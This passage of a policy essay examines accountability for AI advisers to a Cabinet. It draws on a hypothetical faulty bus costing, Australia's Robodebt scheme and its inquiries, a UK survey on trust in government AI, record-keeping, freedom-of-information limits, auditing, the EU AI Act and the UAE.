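Under their framework, governments should keep clear and just human lines of accountability, make sure people can verify that a system works correctly, and introduce AI only where it harms neither the faithful execution of the law nor the long-term stability of the state. Thompson argued similarly in 2014 that individuals should be held responsible for the design of the organisations in which failures happen. In the bus case, both approaches would place responsibility on whoever decided that one person could check 60 costings a day, rather than on the junior official.

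The second rule is harder to follow in a Cabinet than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They argue that people can verify a system from its inputs and outputs without understanding its workings, and give the example of software that highlights the disputed points in two documents. A person can check its work by reading both documents, just as anyone could have checked whether the bus paper included depots. But nobody can verify a forecast of passenger numbers until the buses have run for a year or two, and reading can't verify a judgement that buses matter more than a clinic. For advice like that, a government can at most show that the adviser has done well on similar questions, and name the person who chose to rely on it.

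### How a legal warning disappeared

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how responsibility can be spread across different people in practice. Ministers approved the unlawful scheme even though lawyers had already warned officials about it. Robodebt used a fixed calculation, not a language model, to look for overpaid welfare benefits, and people wrote the Cabinet papers that proposed it.

The calculation divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$13,000 in total, then lose the job and claim benefits. Averaging put that person's income at A$500 in every fortnight, so the system treated them as having hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. Anyone who could not prove otherwise received a demand for repayment. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according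 to The New Daily (2023).

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces how the legal warning got lost. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had internal legal advice that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, wanted to use averaging anyway. In February 2015 a briefing went to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme read the briefing as acknowledging that averaging would require a change in the law. The proposal that reached Cabinet's spending committee that March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

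In between, according to the anti-corruption commission, senior Human Services official Mark Withnell deliberately told officials in the other department that the scheme would not involve averaging. The commission also blames a rushed timetable, pressure to deliver the savings, and a compliance branch that was profoundly ignorant of social security law and did not properly involve its own lawyers.

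Ministers on the committee were poorly placed to notice. The scheme was part of one of 51 proposals from a single portfolio. The committee met almost constantly for six to eight weeks, in sessions of four to six hours. It worked from the finance department's summaries, with "usually scant regard to the attachments". Morrison gave this account of the committee's methods under oath, and the commission accepted it.

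An outside check failed two years later. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 after public criticism. The commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the investigation. That April, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme ran until September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of it did not comply.

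Given access to both the February briefing and the March proposal, a capable AI adviser might have helped. It could have alerted the committee that the need for a new law had vanished within a month, and prompted members to ask why. But Withnell's department would have had an obvious reason to keep the briefing off the list of approved sources. With only the March proposal, the adviser would have produced a clear summary that did not reveal the paper was misleading.

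### Who has answered for Robodebt

The government elected in 2022 set up the Robodebt Royal Commission. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations and included a sealed chapter referring individuals for further investigation. Six of them were referred to the anti-corruption commission, which decided in 2024 to take no action. The anti-corruption commission's inspector then found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and the investigation began in April 2025.

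In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, who had since served as prime minister and left politics. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions in its hearings could not be used in a criminal trial. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that all the investigations that followed the Royal Commission have ended. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account by the government without warning. She told reporters that the outcome was "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

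The other consequences fell mostly on institutions. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, but it could not penalise those who had left. The government settled with victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020 and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Taxpayers funded both settlements. They also paid A$2.55 million in legal costs for the former ministers who gave evidence, according to InQld's *Robodebt concerns ‘dismissed or ignored’ by Coalition ministers, Commission finds* (2023).

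The two inquiries disagreed about what a minister should notice. The Royal Commission thought Morrison had received a warning in February and raised the possibility that he dishonestly avoided asking an obvious question. The anti-corruption commission thought it unlikely that a minister working at that pace would have spotted the inconsistency, and held that he was entitled to rely on his department. A later minister, Christian Porter, said he had acted in good faith on the advice he received, AAP reported. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, a political opponent quoted the Royal Commission's view that Porter should at least have told his department to show him its legal advice.

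The National Anti-Corruption Commission excused ministers for relying on summaries because department heads had signed off the papers, a step it called a "warranty". If an AI adviser writes the summary, a minister can fairly claim the same excuse only if a named person has vouched for the summary in the same way. If ministers were excused without such a person, nobody could be blamed for a misleading summary.

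The Royal Commission's other reforms concern the paper itself. Australia has implemented its recommendations on the budget process, which include independent legal advice. The anti-corruption commission thinks a written legal opinion attached to such a proposal would be the most effective protection. A lawyer's signed opinion is also a sensible requirement for proposals that an AI adviser has declared lawful. *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, calls for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

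### Why people feel they lose control

Robodebt's victims had good reason to feel powerless. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested whether people feel that way about government AI even when it works. They ran a survey experiment in the UK and analysed answers from 1,198 people. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, one each on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some descriptions had officials doing the work, while others had AI doing it and emphasised the benefits. The rest were like the AI descriptions but added a paragraph on one risk: that the government could no longer manage without the AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

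After each description, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that the country was losing control over important government decisions. When they read only about the benefits of AI, trust rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but the sense of lost control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5. When they also read about a risk, trust fell below the level for human officials and the sense of lost control reached about 5.4. The share of participants who rated lost control above the midpoint rose from 45.4% with human officials to 81.6% when the description mentioned dependence on AI. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a risk wanted the government to use less AI.

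The large effects are probably due in part to hearing bad news of any kind, because participants did not read a matching paragraph about the failings of human officials. The small effect is more interesting because it appeared when people had read only good news. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains encourage wider use until people learn about the risks and withdraw their support.

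The experiment did not cover advice to ministers. Most people will never deal directly with a Cabinet's AI adviser. They might therefore care less about it, or they might care more because they cannot see what it does or appeal against it. The three risks still suggest that a government would need to offer a Cabinet that can work when the system is switched off, a way to challenge the system's advice, and a record that outsiders can inspect.

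### What the decision record should keep

The inquiry into the buses could name the faulty update only because someone had kept a note of when the office installed it. Ordinary Cabinet records would not include that. Nor could investigators just ask the adviser the same question again two years later, because a language model can answer one prompt in different ways and suppliers withdraw old versions. The government has to store the advice when the adviser gives it, along with enough of its setting to make sense of it:

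- The standing instructions and the prompts, so that investigators can see whether someone told the adviser to favour growth or ignore capital costs.
- The list of approved sources on that day and the passages the adviser used. This would show whether a report on the depots was missing from the list or was there and unread.
- The model version, its settings and the date of every change.
- The summary and recommendation exactly as each minister saw them, including drafts that officials rejected.
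- What people then did: who approved, changed or overrode the advice, when, and for what reason.

The model's account of its reasoning is also worth keeping, as long as nobody treats it as proof of how the model reached its answer.

Ministers' private questions to the AI are the difficult part of the record. They would show whether the transport minister asked "where will these charge?" and got a wrong answer, which would clear her, or asked nothing. But a minister who expects an inquiry to read her private questions may stop asking them, or put them to a chatbot on her own phone, where the government keeps no record. One compromise would be to seal these exchanges and let only a formal inquiry open them. An auditor could read the rest of the record straight away, because it concerns the system more than the minister.

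More records do not guarantee agreement about who knew what. The Australian government gave the Robodebt Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses appeared before it. The anti-corruption commission had much of the same evidence but reached different conclusions about several people. A log would have settled some factual questions, such as which papers a minister opened, but not what he understood.

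Caputo proposes a fuller version of this record for American agencies, which he calls a "Model and System Dossier". It would describe a system's purpose, data, error rates and known weaknesses, list every change to it, and name the official responsible for it. It would also state whether the people who review the system's output use their discretion in practice. The agency would have to update the dossier and give notice for any significant change, such as one that alters how often the system reaches a given result or which factors drive that result.

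If the office had followed that last rule, it would have caught the faulty update before installing it. It could have run both versions on 50 old papers with known gaps in their costs. If the old version had found 45 of the gaps and the new one 30, the office would probably have kept the old version. Otherwise, ministers would have known about the difference before they considered the buses.

### Cabinet secrecy and information requests

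In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* published Peter Kyle's ChatGPT records, which it had obtained through a freedom of information request. Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. The release showed that a British department would treat a minister's chatbot exchanges as official information when he had used the chatbot for his job.

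A Cabinet adviser's records would be much harder to obtain. Britain's Freedom of Information Act lets departments withhold information about the formulation of policy and communications between ministers, including Cabinet proceedings, if the public interest favours secrecy. Ministers can also override an order to disclose, as Jack Straw did in 2009 to keep the Cabinet minutes on the Iraq war secret. But once the government has decided on a policy, the statistics that informed it lose the protection given to policy formulation. A requester might therefore get the adviser's passenger forecast for the buses but not its recommendation.

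The public could therefore read a minister's questions about podcasts but not the advice behind a major spending decision, which is a little perverse. But there is a good reason to withhold that advice, because an AI adviser's log could reveal which ministers doubted a policy they must all defend.

Other countries have different rules on disclosing Cabinet documents. Australia exempts them without a public interest test. The Robodebt inquiry recommended repealing that exemption, but the government declined. Since 2019, New Zealand's policy has been to publish most Cabinet papers within 30 working days of a decision, with sensitive parts removed. A government that followed New Zealand's policy could publish the adviser's summary and recommendation with the paper and keep ministers' questions private. Outsiders might then have noticed the missing depots before any buses were ordered.

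### Auditors and suppliers

When the public cannot see the record, someone independent has to inspect it. Caputo suggests combining three kinds of auditor: a unit inside each agency; outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress; and a central team for the systems with the greatest impact. As an incentive for agencies, he proposes what he calls "deference to audit". If an agency has tested, documented and monitored its AI to a set standard, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable, and challengers would have to identify a specific flaw.

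His proposal relies on lawsuits, and hardly anyone can sue over a Cabinet's decision to buy buses. An auditor reporting to parliament would have to take the courts' place. Britain's National Audit Office already examines whether departments spend money well, although it may not question the merits of a policy. It could therefore test whether the AI adviser misses costs, and leave parliament to debate whether the towns needed a railway.

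Audits can also give false reassurance. The Ombudsman's 2017 report was an outside review of Robodebt, an automated system, and it helped the scheme continue for more than two years because officials had misled the reviewer. Auditors of an AI adviser should take logs directly from the system and run their own test papers through it. They should repeat this regularly, since a test in January shows little about a version installed in June.

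Caputo expects suppliers to resist scrutiny by claiming that test results and model details are trade secrets, and to design systems that are costly to replace. He wants government contracts to include audit rights, access to data and the freedom to move to another provider. Courts could let experts examine secrets in confidence. He argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions that affect people's rights.

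Britain's Post Office scandal shows the risk of waiting until a system fails to decide who answers for it. Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software showed false shortfalls in local branches, and between 1999 and 2015 the courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in them. They had almost no control over the software but took the blame for its errors, while staff at Fujitsu knew it had bugs. A public inquiry eventually made Fujitsu's employees explain themselves, long after many of the victims had served their sentences.

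For the buses, a contract could have required the supplier to report any known loss of performance to a named official within a day, and to send its engineers to a parliamentary committee if asked. Disclosing the loss only on page 14 of the technical notes would then have been a breach of contract instead of a defence. The supplier would still not have been responsible for the whole failure, because the government chose to install the update untested and a ministry wrote the faulty estimate.

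### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements, including record-keeping, risk management and human oversight, for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. The annex listing these uses includes systems that help judges to research and apply the law, systems that assess who may receive public benefits, and systems meant to influence how people vote. Policy advice to ministers is not listed, so software that helps a Cabinet decide a national budget faces looser rules than software that helps a judge decide a case.

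Lawmakers did this because they built the list mostly around harm to identifiable people, such as a claimant or a defendant, and a Cabinet's decision usually reaches people through later decisions that other rules cover. The bus case shows the weakness of relying on those later decisions, because the towns lose their service without any official deciding anything about a particular resident.

An AI adviser to a Cabinet in an EU country could still fall under other parts of the Act. The company that develops a general-purpose model has to document it, whatever its customers do with it. An adviser also used for something on the Act's high-risk list, such as ranking benefit claimants, would be high-risk for that use. The European Commission can add new uses within the areas already on the list. One area is "administration of justice and democratic processes", so the Commission could arguably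 add advice to ministers if it found a comparable risk to fundamental rights. The Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security.

The Act might not have covered even Robodebt. Checking benefits is on the list, but the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules people have written, and Robodebt carried out such a rule when it divided a year's income by 26.

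### Scrutiny without a parliament that can compel answers

The Act does not cover a system that only the UAE's Cabinet uses, and the UAE has no general freedom of information law. Its constitution requires ministers to answer questions from members of the consultative Federal National Council, but the Cabinet can keep a subject off the council's agenda by declaring that discussion would harm the country's highest interests.

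Scrutiny from above can still be effective. A ruler who wants to know why the buses are idle can summon the minister, the supplier and the head of the office that runs the adviser, and dismiss any of them the same day. Australia, by contrast, took almost eleven years to get from a Cabinet committee's approval of Robodebt to findings of corruption against two retired officials. But rulers can act quickly only on problems they hear about, and officials have less reason to report a failure to the leader who launched the system.

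The UAE also has a federal audit body, the UAE Accountability Authority, which could examine the Cabinet AI Advisor's records without making Cabinet papers public. The Authority would be better placed to criticise the system if it reported to the President rather than to the Cabinet, which uses the system. It could publish a few totals each year, such as how many errors its auditors found in a random sample and how many updates the office installed without testing.

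Companies and foreign governments could also ask for evidence. A supplier with shareholders or customers abroad has to answer some questions there about how well its products work. A government thinking of copying the Emirati system could require an independent test on its own old Cabinet papers before buying it. Such evidence could show whether the adviser usually detects omissions like the missing depots, but not who left them out of the estimate.
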